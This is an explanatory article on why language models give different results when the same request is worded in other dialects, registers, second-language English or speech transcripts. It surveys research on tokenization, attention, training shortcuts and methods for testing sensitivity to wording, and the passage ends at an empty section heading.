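# How language models handle the same instruction in different wordings: regional, cultural and spoken variation

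## The same task in different words

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People tell it what they want in ordinary language, and they word the same request differently depending on where they live, how they learned to ask for things, whether English is their first language, and whether they type or talk. A model that does a task well under one wording may do it badly, or not at all, under another. Researchers often call this prompt sensitivity or instruction sensitivity. A plainer term is sensitivity to wording, meaning how much a model's results change when only the wording changes.

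Suppose a landlord writes a tenant a two-page letter to say that the rent will rise on 1 April and that any objection is due by 15 March. The tenant pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks for a three-sentence summary. Here are five ways of asking.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard written American English | Summarize this letter in three sentences. |
| Indian English | Kindly summarise the below letter in three sentences only. |
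| Indirect polite form | I was hoping to have a summary of this letter, three sentences long, if that isn't too much trouble. |
| Second-language English | This letter, please you make for me summary of three sentence. |
| Raw speech transcript | okay so um this letter can you can you sum it up for me in two no sorry three sentences |

Each row is one wording, a particular way of expressing a task to a model. All five are invented, but the kinds of difference they show are real. Many people in Delhi or Chennai would type the first one. Some differences are in vocabulary ("sum it up" for "summarize", "the below letter" for "this letter"). The Indian English row belongs to a variety, a form of a language that a region or community uses, and its final "only" adds emphasis without changing the limit. The fourth row is second-language English, written by someone whose first language is not English;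 "sentence" has lost its plural ending and the letter has moved to the front. The polite row contains neither a command nor a question, so the reader has to infer that the hope is a request. The last row is a transcript, the text that speech recognition passes to the model. It has no punctuation and keeps the disfluencies of speech: a filler ("um"), a repetition ("can you can you") and a self-correction ("two no sorry three"). The self-correction matters a lot here because the first number is wrong.

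What has to survive all this is short. The model must summarise, it must summarise this letter, and the summary must have three sentences.

### When two wordings ask for the same thing

Taken literally, a sixth wording, "Give me this letter in three lines," is a different task from the five in the table, though many people would mean the same thing by it in conversation. How much fits on a line depends on the screen, and three sentences about rent can easily take eight lines on a phone. A three-sentence reply would therefore be right for the other five wordings but wrong for this one. A tester who grouped all six together would count their own grouping mistake as a failure by the model.

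The usual definition of a paraphrase does not settle such cases. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as stretches of language with the same meaning, possibly in different words and structures, and gives several pairs whose meanings match only in some contexts. For example, "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" match only if the club is a nightclub. Whether "lines" and "sentences" mean the same thing also depends on context.

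A test needs a firmer definition of equivalence, which can be based on the correct answers. Let A(w) be the set of responses that count as correct under wording w. Two wordings w₁ and w₂ are equivalent when A(w₁) = A(w₂), meaning that every response that is correct for one is correct for the other. It isn't enough for the sets to overlap, or for one to contain the other. Three very short sentences might fit on three lines and so satisfy both a request for three sentences and a request for three lines, but the two requests are not equivalent. Similarly, "in at most three sentences" allows every summary that "in three sentences" allows, but also allows a summary of two sentences. This definition ignores much of what a linguist would call meaning. The polite wording conveys deference and the transcript conveys haste, but neither changes which summaries are correct.

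In *Lost in the Request*, a study of email assistants, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) apply nearly this test. They rewrote each request in several styles and varieties of English but kept the same requested information or action, supporting evidence, names, numbers, dates and expected outcome. A program first threw out any rewrite that had lost a number. That check alone would let "3 lines" through, since the 3 is still there. A language model then judged whether any answer that was correct for one version would be correct for the other. Two of the researchers also labelled 120 rewrites by hand and agreed with each other on every judgement about intent.

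Some requests are harder to reword than others. On WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, only 64 of 90 indirect rewrites passed the checks. The originals named a specific record to modify, and rewrites that only hinted at the operation often dropped the record's identifier too. People who hint presumably also leave out such details. When they do, the request is incomplete, and making a model less sensitive to wording will not supply the missing details.

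Tests of regional and social varieties use the same idea. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduces a benchmark of reasoning problems with known correct answers that people rewrote in African American English. If the rewriters kept the meaning, a changed question can't explain a wrong answer.

### Tokens, training and scoring

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives an example in which "doing" might be a single token, while "doin" might be split into "do" and "in". A model can therefore receive different token sequences for two spellings that a person reads as the same word.

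Instruction tuning means training a model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Before this training, a model has only learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and it follows instructions poorly. In *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, a survey of the field's earlier years, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) report that the untuned GPT-2 performed poorly on the kind of instructions that researchers write for human crowd workers. Tuning helped a great deal and made models less sensitive to small paraphrases. But according to the survey, rephrasing an instruction or replacing a word can still change a model's results substantially.

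Testers measure this with a benchmark, a fixed collection of items with agreed answers. An item is one question or task, however it is worded, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. Chen and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give each task in a single wording. Their accuracy figures hold for that wording and may not hold when other people word the task differently.

When the answer is a number or a name, a program can compare it with the reference. A summary of a letter has no single right text, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges are cheap and quick, but they have biases. Lou and colleagues note that GPT-4 was biased toward longer texts when used as a judge. Testers can partly correct for such biases by breaking the instruction into points that anyone can verify. For example, Lou and colleagues turn an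 instruction to write at least 25 sentences into a yes-or-no question about the output. For the landlord's letter, a program can count the sentences, and the judge need only decide whether the summary is faithful.

### Two ways to fail

If the model receives the second-language wording and writes a courteous reply to the landlord, or summarises the letter in six sentences, it has not done what the tenant asked. If it writes a three-sentence summary for all five wordings but leaves the 15 March deadline out of the one it writes from the transcript, it has followed the instruction but done the work less well for that wording.

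In *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) make this distinction for speech language models, which take in recorded speech directly, along with an instruction. They call the first failure "instruction following failure" and the second "instruction-induced performance instability". They measured both by giving three open models seven wordings of each of four tasks.

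In one transcription test, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct complied with the instruction "Recognize the speech, only output the transcription" on 98.6% of recordings from a standard set of clearly read speech. When the instruction began "Accurately transcribe every word spoken in the supplied recording" and ended with the same demand, the model complied on 29.0%. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) rose from 4.9% to 72.2%. Nearly all of the 72.2% comes from the 71% of outputs that did not comply, because Peng and colleagues score those as if they were empty, an error of 100%. By rough arithmetic, the outputs that did comply had about 4% of their words wrong under either instruction, so the model's ability to recognise speech almost certainly did not collapse. An output usually failed if it had more than two added words, for example a prefix announcing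 the transcription. A person would hardly notice such a prefix, but it can break a program that expects bare text.

In emotion recognition, SALMONN-13B's accuracy varied with the wording even though its compliance did not. It returned one of the four permitted labels for every recording under every wording, but it was right 32.4% of the time when the instruction began "Do SER" (short for speech emotion recognition) and 42.5% when it began "Identify the speech emotion". Random guessing among four labels would be right about 25% of the time.

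These are small models from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026, but the distinction carries over. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, as an agent on the WorkBench email tasks, where it had to act by calling software tools. It completed 90.7% of them under the original wording. Formal rewrites, which change the register (the style of language that fits a situation), lowered that rate by 12.2 points, and indirect rewrites lowered it by 10.7. The two losses are close in size but have different causes. Under formal wording, the share of tasks in which the model called no tool at all rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. Under indirect wording, that share reached only 1.5%, and the loss came mostly from actions that matched the required ones less well. Formal wording also reduced unwanted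 changes from 8.9% of tasks to 4.8%, because the model more often did nothing, so a company that monitored only harmful actions would have seen an improvement.

Anyone who deploys a model has to handle the two failures differently. A program can often catch the first by counting sentences or checking whether a tool ran, and then try again. The second passes every such check, and only someone who knows the right answer can spot it. According to Peng and colleagues, practitioners commonly try several phrasings and keep the best one for each task, which is laborious and does not stay reliable. Others fine-tune the model on the task, which makes its output more consistent but tends to tie it to a narrow set of instructions. A company can choose the phrasing only when it writes the instruction itself, not when its customers do.

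Customers see only one answer. A tenant whose dictated request produced a summary without the deadline has no second summary to compare it with, and may well conclude that there is no deadline. Someone who writes second-language English also writes it every day. If such phrasing is rare in the training data and the model does worse on it, the same people are disadvantaged on every request, and an average over all users can hide this completely.

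### When the answer should change

Some variation is welcome. A tenant who writes casually may like a casual summary, and a question about tomorrow's weather should get Celsius or Fahrenheit depending on where the user lives. The facts, the correctness of the answer and any constraint the user has set should stay the same. The summary of the letter should still have three sentences, the right dates and the right rent. OpenAI commits to much the same rule in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts.

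That is an aim, and some models have fallen short of it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed real conversations between people and chatbots before questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom needs medical attention. The conversations came from 1,396 people of known gender, ethnicity and age. In some subject areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B responded differently to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. For medicine and law, however, the researchers picked the questions on which each model was least certain, and with thousands of conversations per question, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. The conversations also differed in both topic and style, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording.

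Welcome and unwelcome variation can be hard to tell apart. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026), a professional language assessor, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 12 prompts in six languages, three times each, and assessed the responses with a scale designed for human language proficiency. French answers averaged 266 words and German ones 205, which may be harmless. Romanian stories differed most from the English ones on the surface, but Baluta credits this to Romanian literary tradition and sees no loss of quality. Answers that fell back on a culturally neutral template do count as a gap. One prompt contained an ambiguous reference, which the model declined to resolve in all three German runs, while in Spanish it chose one reading without saying so. Baluta attributes the difference to German norms of explicitness. That may be right, but whether a user learns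 that a question has two readings seems more a matter of correctness than of cultural style, and three runs of one prompt in each language are too few to decide.

A model can also apply local customs to the wrong user. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) considers a user with a fixed identity who asks a model the same question in two languages, and calls the model inconsistent if the answers disagree in substance. For instance, a prompt in Spanish may lead the model to assume the customs of Spain even though the user's profile points elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to varieties of English. If a user writes Indian English but the model has information that they live in Leeds, a question about when the school year starts should get the answer for England. Without that information, the variety is only a weak clue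 to where the user lives, and it is safer for the model to name the country it is assuming.

Other tasks are about the form of the language itself. Wegmann and colleagues separate tasks where British or American spelling should make no difference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, from tasks where spelling is evidence, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. If the tenant asks the chatbot to correct the English in a draft reply to the landlord, the model should fix a missing plural in the draft but not let one in the request affect its response.

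## Why new wording can change a model's answer

Before a language model processes a request, a small program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on information from other positions. The numbers at a position after a given layer are its hidden state. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the last hidden state. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so an early difference can carry through to the rest of the answer.

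Nothing in this process compares a request with other ways of asking for the same thing. If "sum it up" and "summarize" lead to the same kind of summary, it is because training happened to make the model process the two phrases in similar ways.

Two different texts always produce some difference inside the model, so finding a difference doesn't by itself explain a wrong answer. To show that the difference causes the wrong answer, researchers have to alter it and see whether the answer changes too. Only some of the studies below do this.

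### Tokens and attention

Tokenizers have a single token for most common words, but they break a misspelt word into odd pieces. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how misspellings affect models' scores. They took 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks and altered one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent characters. In another version they kept the words intact and added fillers such as "um" and "you know". On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original questions, 70.6% with keyboard errors, 56.9% with swapped characters and 84.0% with fillers. Three other open models of about the same size showed the same pattern.

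Attention is one place to look for the reason. At position i, the model gives position j the weight

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)),

where s(i, j) is a score for how relevant j is to i. It then adds up the information from all positions in proportion to their weights. The weights sum to 1, so any share that goes to the pieces of a misspelt word is lost to the rest of the text. When Zhu and colleagues swapped characters in 30% of words, the damaged tokens drew 53% of attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. They call this attention diversion. In one GSM8K problem with keyboard errors, the fragments drew 67% of attention, and the model answered 4, a number it had copied from the question, instead of 14.

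The experiments suggest that damaged tokens and diverted attention cause the wrong answers together. When the researchers suppressed attention to unusual tokens, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points, presumably because the model needs the fragments to work out the original word. They then ran four models on damaged questions while copying in parts of the computation from the undamaged ones. Copying in only the attention pattern lowered accuracy in all four models, clearly so in three, because it directed them to the wrong content. Copying in only the embeddings clearly helped one model. Copying in both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models, though not in Qwen3.5-9B. This is evidence of cause, but it comes from one mathematics benchmark with 100 questions per model.

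The evidence that broken-up words matter, rather than longer questions, is more mixed. Length is an unlikely cause, since the fillers did no harm. But in a direct comparison on 500 questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% when neutral padding lengthened the question and 64.2% when keyboard errors lengthened it equally. That difference could easily be chance, and swapped characters, which broke up words just as much as keyboard errors, gave 68.2%. Across 4,160 cases from all four benchmarks, wrong answers were more common where words were more broken up, even after allowing for length, but this correlation doesn't show that the broken-up words caused them.

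Some swaps also change the question. Swapping the digits of 12 gives 21, which changes the correct answer. When a swap hit a number in a GSM8K problem, the models went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues note that a damaged number is still a valid number and that no program could recover the original from the text. So part of the loss on GSM8K comes from changed questions rather than sensitivity to wording. Once the researchers accounted for whether a number had changed, the amount of diverted attention no longer predicted errors.

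They also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks with one word in ten damaged.

| Model | Original | Keyboard errors | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

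GPT-5.4 lost accuracy on text with swapped characters even when it used reasoning. The researchers think reasoning made the loss worse, because a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward. That is possible, but they tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 items per benchmark, and on one benchmark the version without reasoning scored three points higher with swapped characters than without them. They could not see GPT-5.4's attention, so these results show a loss of accuracy but not its mechanism. They did not test GPT-5.4 with the fillers.

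None of these tests used paraphrases or regional varieties. The closest test compared several kinds of error on Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 95% of a sample of 100 GSM8K questions in their original form. Similar-sounding words that speech recognition might confuse did not break up any tokens, and accuracy stayed at 93% or 94%. Errors typical of scanning software broke up more words than swapped characters did, yet accuracy was at least 91%, compared with 79% for swapped characters. The researchers attribute this to scanning errors leaving familiar pieces. If they are right, a spelling such as "doin", which may split into common pieces, should do little harm by itself, but this reasoning does not cover differences in grammar or word choice.

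### What hidden states have in common

Ideally, by the time a model starts to answer, its hidden states would be much the same for two equivalent wordings. Aissi, Romac and colleagues tested this in a text game where a model tidies a house (*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, 2024). They described each situation in four templates: labelled lines, the same lines in another order, lines between tags, and running prose. They compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Hidden states for different situations in the same template had similarities of about 0.99, while those for the same situation in different templates averaged between 0.38 and 0.55, depending on the model.

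The hidden states grouped prompts by template far more than by content. This is partly expected, because two prompts in the same template share most of their text. The templates also differ in order, layout and phrasing, so we can't tell which of these matters. The three models (Flan-T5 with 78 million and 780 million parameters, and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion) were already very small and old in 2024.

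The researchers also trained the models to play the game. After training with only the labelled lines, both Flan-T5 models succeeded more than 90% of the time with that template, but their success rates fell by more than 30 points with running prose. Llama 7B succeeded 90% of the time with the labelled lines and 72% to 79% of the time with the other templates. Training with all four templates made success rates in this game much more even. The hidden states stayed as far apart as before, so separate grouping does not necessarily lead to uneven results.

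In a third version, the models practised the game in only one template, while an extra training term made their hidden states for the same situation more similar across all four. Similarity across templates rose above 0.8. On a fifth template that no model had practised, the smallest model succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary practice with all four. The two larger models gained 6 and 10 points. This is better evidence than the grouping alone, because the researchers deliberately changed the representation and the results improved.

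In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples and instructions lead a model to the same internal description of a task. The examples were pairs (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago), and the instructions were sentences such as "Map a country to its capital city". Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. The researchers took a prompt that did not convey the task, replaced one head's output with its usual output during the task, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. They then picked the 20 most influential heads for examples and the 20 most influential for instructions.

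In two Llama models with 3 billion parameters, the two sets had seven heads in common, and in two with 8 billion they had four. Most of the heads differed, but the overlap was greater than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. This method is causal because it involves changing the model and observing its answer. Adding the combined output of the instruction heads to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

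However, examples and instructions differ much more than two wordings of one instruction do. Davidson and colleagues also compared instructions of at most 16 tokens with longer ones and found that the model used nearly the same heads for both. That is mildly reassuring, but they kept only the five instructions that worked best for each of about 50 simple tasks. This excluded wordings that the model handled badly, which might have used other heads.

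### Sentence patterns that stand for subjects

A model can also learn to rely on the wrong part of a sentence. If one grammatical pattern nearly always appears with geography questions in the training data, the pattern helps to predict the answer, and a model can use it as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on facts such as which country a city is in or who wrote a book, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The patterns used neutral wording, along the lines of one thing having an association with another, so the words themselves gave no hint of the subject.

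The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts in their usual pattern and 40% in a pattern from another subject. It still completed 93% when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, so the grammar could outweigh the meaning. Random words in the same pattern lowered accuracy to 13%. Paraphrases with a new structure, which are the closest to what real users do, lowered accuracy from 94% to 84% in the largest model and from 93% to 53% in the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters. Size helped with these paraphrases, but not with paraphrases in another subject's pattern, where the largest model completed 50%.

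Because the researchers planted the link themselves, this is good evidence that such training data can cause the failure, but it does not show how strong these links are in ordinary data. They then tested OLMo-2-7B on tasks from FlanV2, an instruction collection used in its training. On one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, accuracy with synonyms was 85% for templates the model associated with an item and 48% for other templates. But they identified the associated templates by checking where the model had already answered the item correctly, so part of the gap comes from this selection. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, but Shaib and colleagues call this result speculative because they do not know whether OpenAI trained it on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

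If ordinary data do contain such links, they could explain some failures. Sentences that begin "I was hoping to have" probably appear much more often in letters and emails than in instructions, so a model that has learned this may answer the tenant's polite request with a courteous letter. Similarly, a grammatical feature of a regional variety could make the model more likely to produce song lyrics or social media posts, if the feature appears mostly in such texts in its training data. These are guesses, but a tester could check them by varying the grammar and keeping the vocabulary fixed.

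### Likely and unlikely text

A broader explanation starts from next-token prediction, the first and longest stage of training. This stage lowers the model's average error, which can be written as

L = Σ f(w) × e(w),

where f(w) is the share of the training text with wording of type w and e(w) is the model's average error on that type. If one type makes up 10% of the text and another 0.01%, the same improvement in e lowers L a thousand times as much for the first. Training therefore favours common wording, except where learning it also improves the model on rare wording.

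McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this pressure remains visible even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the correct output is likely text and when the input is likely text. Their results are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the numbers are now history:

| What varied | Task for GPT-4 | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
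|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |
| Output | Reverse a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encode a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

They found that the likelihood of the input generally mattered less than the likelihood of the output. Equivalent wordings of a request have the same correct answer, so rewording the request doesn't change how likely that answer is. It changes only the likelihood of the input, which has the weaker effect, unless the wording is so unusual that the model mistakes a common task for a rare one. The frequency account therefore predicts a moderate loss of accuracy for someone who asks in a rare variety of English and accepts a reply in standard English. The loss should grow with the number of rare features in the request, and shrink if the variety shares most of its words and grammar with standard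 English. It should be much larger when the reply also has to be in the variety, because then the output is unlikely too.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, provide some support from inside the models. They gave ten models true and false statements and trained a small classifier to tell them apart from the hidden states. They scored it by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. They measured how unlikely a text is by its perplexity,

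PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gives to each of the N tokens after seeing the ones before it. Higher perplexity means less expected text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored at least 0.96 on simple facts in their original form. The score fell as typing errors, stray punctuation or unusual word order raised the perplexity. The word order came from a program that imitates Yoda in *Star Wars*, which is not far from "This letter, please you make for me summary".

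The researchers trained a new classifier for each altered set of statements, so the drop does not come from using a classifier on text unlike its training data. The drop was about as steep for questions that the model answers correctly in their standard form. With this classifier, Llama 3.1 70B declined most and Gemma-3 4B hardly at all, so larger models were not more robust.

Two other results do not fit the frequency account well. Translation into French or Spanish barely raised perplexity but hurt performance more than the other changes did. Subjects with more likely text were also not more robust. Performance fell sharply on US history questions, which had low perplexity, but held up on electrical engineering questions, which had higher perplexity. A variety could therefore be well represented in the training data and still be weakly connected to facts that the model learned from standard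 English. The fillers in Zhu and colleagues' tests are also hard to reconcile with the account, since "um" in the middle of a mathematics problem is unlikely to be common in written text.

All this evidence is correlational. A typing error makes text less likely and also removes information, and Haller and colleagues cannot fully separate the two effects. A classifier shows only what information can be extracted from the hidden states, and the model may not use that information when it answers.

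The largest study of individual words also suggests that word frequency alone doesn't explain why some wordings work better. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, which gave 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with high and stable scores contained more technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". Technical terms are not especially common in general text, but they narrow down what the writer wants, which may matter more than how often they appear in the model's training data.

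The researchers also report a "scaling law" in which instructions with higher average scores show less variation in score across rewrites, and the variation accounts for 70% of the differences in the average. This is partly arithmetic, because one low score both lowers the average and increases the variation. If ten answers score 90 and an eleventh scores 20, the average falls from 90 to 84 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 20. Scores also cannot go above 100, so an average near 100 leaves little room for variation.

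Many of the rewrites are not equivalent to the original instruction. Some add vague conditions such as "if applicable", yet the judge scored every answer against the original. Xie and colleagues tested their finding by adding technical terms and directions to prompts. For coding tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell by 40% and the average rose from 77 to 83, but for creative writing the average fell from 79 to 73. One of their examples turns a request to sort a list into a request to use the QuickSort method, a more specific task for which answers naturally vary less. The experiment shows that more specific requests get more predictable answers, not that technical words make a model less sensitive to equivalent wordings.

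### Why many templates are not enough

Developers can write each instruction-tuning task in many ways, but how well this prepares a model for new wording depends on which ways they choose. A thousand templates in standard written English may differ in vocabulary, length and layout, yet include no missing articles, hinted requests or mid-sentence corrections. Adding another thousand of the same kind gives the model more training on wording it already handles. In the game that Aissi and colleagues used, the smallest model averaged 88% on the four templates it was trained on and 77% on the new one.

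How developers assemble training data can also create shortcuts. FlanV2 fits its examples into fixed templates, with a separate set for each task, so a model can identify the task from the template alone, whatever the words mean. Adding more templates per task does not remove that signal unless different tasks share them. Shaib and colleagues therefore recommend varying sentence structure within each subject area, not just across the whole collection.

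Training on ordinary text cannot fully make up for gaps in the instruction data. Davidson and colleagues found that the internal signal they extracted from instructions was much more effective after instruction tuning and related training, whereas models could already pick up tasks from examples before it. A model may have been trained on millions of posts in African American English or news stories from India, but on few requests in those varieties paired with good responses. It could then continue such text fluently but still respond unreliably to requests in the same variety.

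## How to test a model with many wordings of one task

None of these mechanisms lets a tester predict how much accuracy a given model will lose on a given wording, so testers have to measure it. They collect wordings of a task, check that the wordings are equivalent, run the model on every item in every wording, score the answers and summarise the results. A mistake at any step can make a model look more or less sensitive to wording than it is.

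The method took its present form in 2024, when Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues published *State of What Art?*. They collected about 5,000 rewordings of the instructions for 39 tasks and gathered some 6.5 million answers from 20 models, mostly open ones with no more than 15 billion parameters. Small edits had large and sometimes opposite effects on different models. On tasks about letters and words, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

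In these tests the instruction is a template with a gap for the material, and it stays the same for every item. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) objected in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* that users don't write like that. They took a set of whole user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each answer from the tested model with an answer it had written itself. A score of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. Llama-2-70b-chat averaged 29.2% over all wordings, but 9.4% on the worst wording of each request.

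With shared templates, a tester can ask which wording works best over all items. When each request is reworded separately, the tester can compare wordings only within that request, because the third wording of one request has nothing in common with the third wording of another. A test of varieties or registers allows both comparisons if every item appears once in each style, for example once in standard American English, once in Indian English and once as a transcript.

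### Collecting the wordings

Requests from real users are the best evidence of how people ask. But two users rarely want exactly the same thing, and nobody has written down the correct answers to their requests. A tester can instead give many people the same task and have each request it in their own words. However, people tend to copy phrases from the description they are given, and they may write more carefully than usual if they know they are in a study.

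Researchers can also write the wordings themselves. For 14 of their tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them. The models' results were about as inconsistent as with computer-generated wordings. But writing by hand is slow, and a few researchers will mostly produce the wordings that researchers use.

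Changes made by rule are easy to repeat and check. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 mathematical word problems with variants that change only the characters' names or the format of numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". But someone has to write a rule for each kind of change, and it is hard to write one for politeness. The tester also has to choose how strong the change should be. In the main tests of *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error, far more errors than most people make.

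A language model can produce hundreds of wordings in minutes. Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to rephrase an instruction, or to describe the task and then write new instructions from the description. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which covers 23 models, used a language model to swap words for synonyms and list every replacement, so that a checker could quickly see what had changed. A separate procedure changed the sentence structure but kept the words.

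Models mostly write fluent standard English, so their paraphrases leave a serious gap in tests of regional or spoken language. Cao and colleagues also revised their paraphrases by hand until they read fluently. That suited their purpose, but it removes features of many real requests, such as missing articles and mid-sentence corrections. Romanou and colleagues found that rewordings by GPT-4o did little harm to most models' performance, and they suspect that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. A test with only model-written paraphrases therefore probably understates how much wording matters to users.

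### Checking that the wordings are equivalent

Two wordings are equivalent when the same answers count as correct for both. Testers usually include this condition when they request paraphrases. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), for example, asks for paraphrases that keep the same intent and constraints, with no requirement added or removed. The results still need checking. When Mizrahi and colleagues read all their generated instructions, they accepted 90% for the LMentry benchmark and 84% for BIG-bench Hard.

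They then ranked the models with and without the faulty instructions and got almost the same order, so they concluded that testers don't need to check the instructions by hand. That conclusion holds for the measures they used, which depend on a model's average and best results, but not for worst-case measures, because a faulty wording is likely to be the one that a model fails. If 10% of paraphrases are faulty and each item has ten paraphrases, about 65% of items will have at least one faulty paraphrase.

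A language model can do part of the checking. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether typing errors, deleted small words, and merged or split words had removed anything a question needed. It flagged 5 of 2,400 altered questions, including one where splitting "greater than" could change the logic. Three people judged a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 flagged so few questions, most of the other 6% are probably ones that the people considered damaged and GPT-5 did not flag. Damage at that rate has little effect on an average score but can matter a lot when a test looks for each item's worst wording.

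A program can easily check that each wording keeps every number and name from the original. People can then focus on reviewing the wordings the model failed on, mixed with some it handled correctly, without being told which are which.

### Running and scoring

A tester should use the same items for every wording. Suppose 200 wordings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the tester tries each on its own random sample of 100 items. By chance alone, the best wording will typically score more than 25 points above the worst. Using the same items prevents differences in difficulty from skewing the comparison, because they affect all the wordings alike. Everything else should stay fixed too, including the hidden instructions that a company puts before the user's message, and each prompt should start a new conversation.

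Scoring can itself create differences between wordings. A program that accepts only an exact string may mark a correct answer wrong because one wording led the model to add a full stop. An LLM judge is also sensitive to how the tester words the judging instruction. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of the instruction to judge answers from four models, and the ranking of the four changed in 36% of the versions. It is safest to use one judging instruction and to show the judge the task in its standard wording every time, because a judge that reads the user's dialect may grade the same answer differently.

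### Repeating the same prompt

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on every item under every wording, so wording has no effect on its accuracy. If a tester runs each of four wordings once, the model will still get only about 66% of items right under all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

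Running one wording four times and calculating the same figures from the repeats shows how much the answers vary by chance. If the repeats also give 66%, as the different wordings did, the test has found no sensitivity to wording. Turning off the model's randomness reduces this variation, but answers from commercial services can still vary.

How many repeats a test needs depends on its purpose. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of data science tasks, used about 100 runs per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing a request and complying with it. A single run matched the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%.

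*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives a rule for choosing K, the number of repeats. An evaluator runs 100 items ten times each, then calculates s², the average variance between runs of the same item, and V, the variance between the items' average scores. K is large enough when s²/K is much smaller than V.

This rule suits a single accuracy figure, but it is too lenient for comparing wordings. When every wording gets the same items, most of V cancels out, but the noise between runs remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports the same pattern when two models are compared on the same questions, with the models' answers typically adding more noise than the choice of questions. A tester should therefore compare s²/K with the differences between wordings, which are usually much smaller than V.

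### Changing the task on purpose

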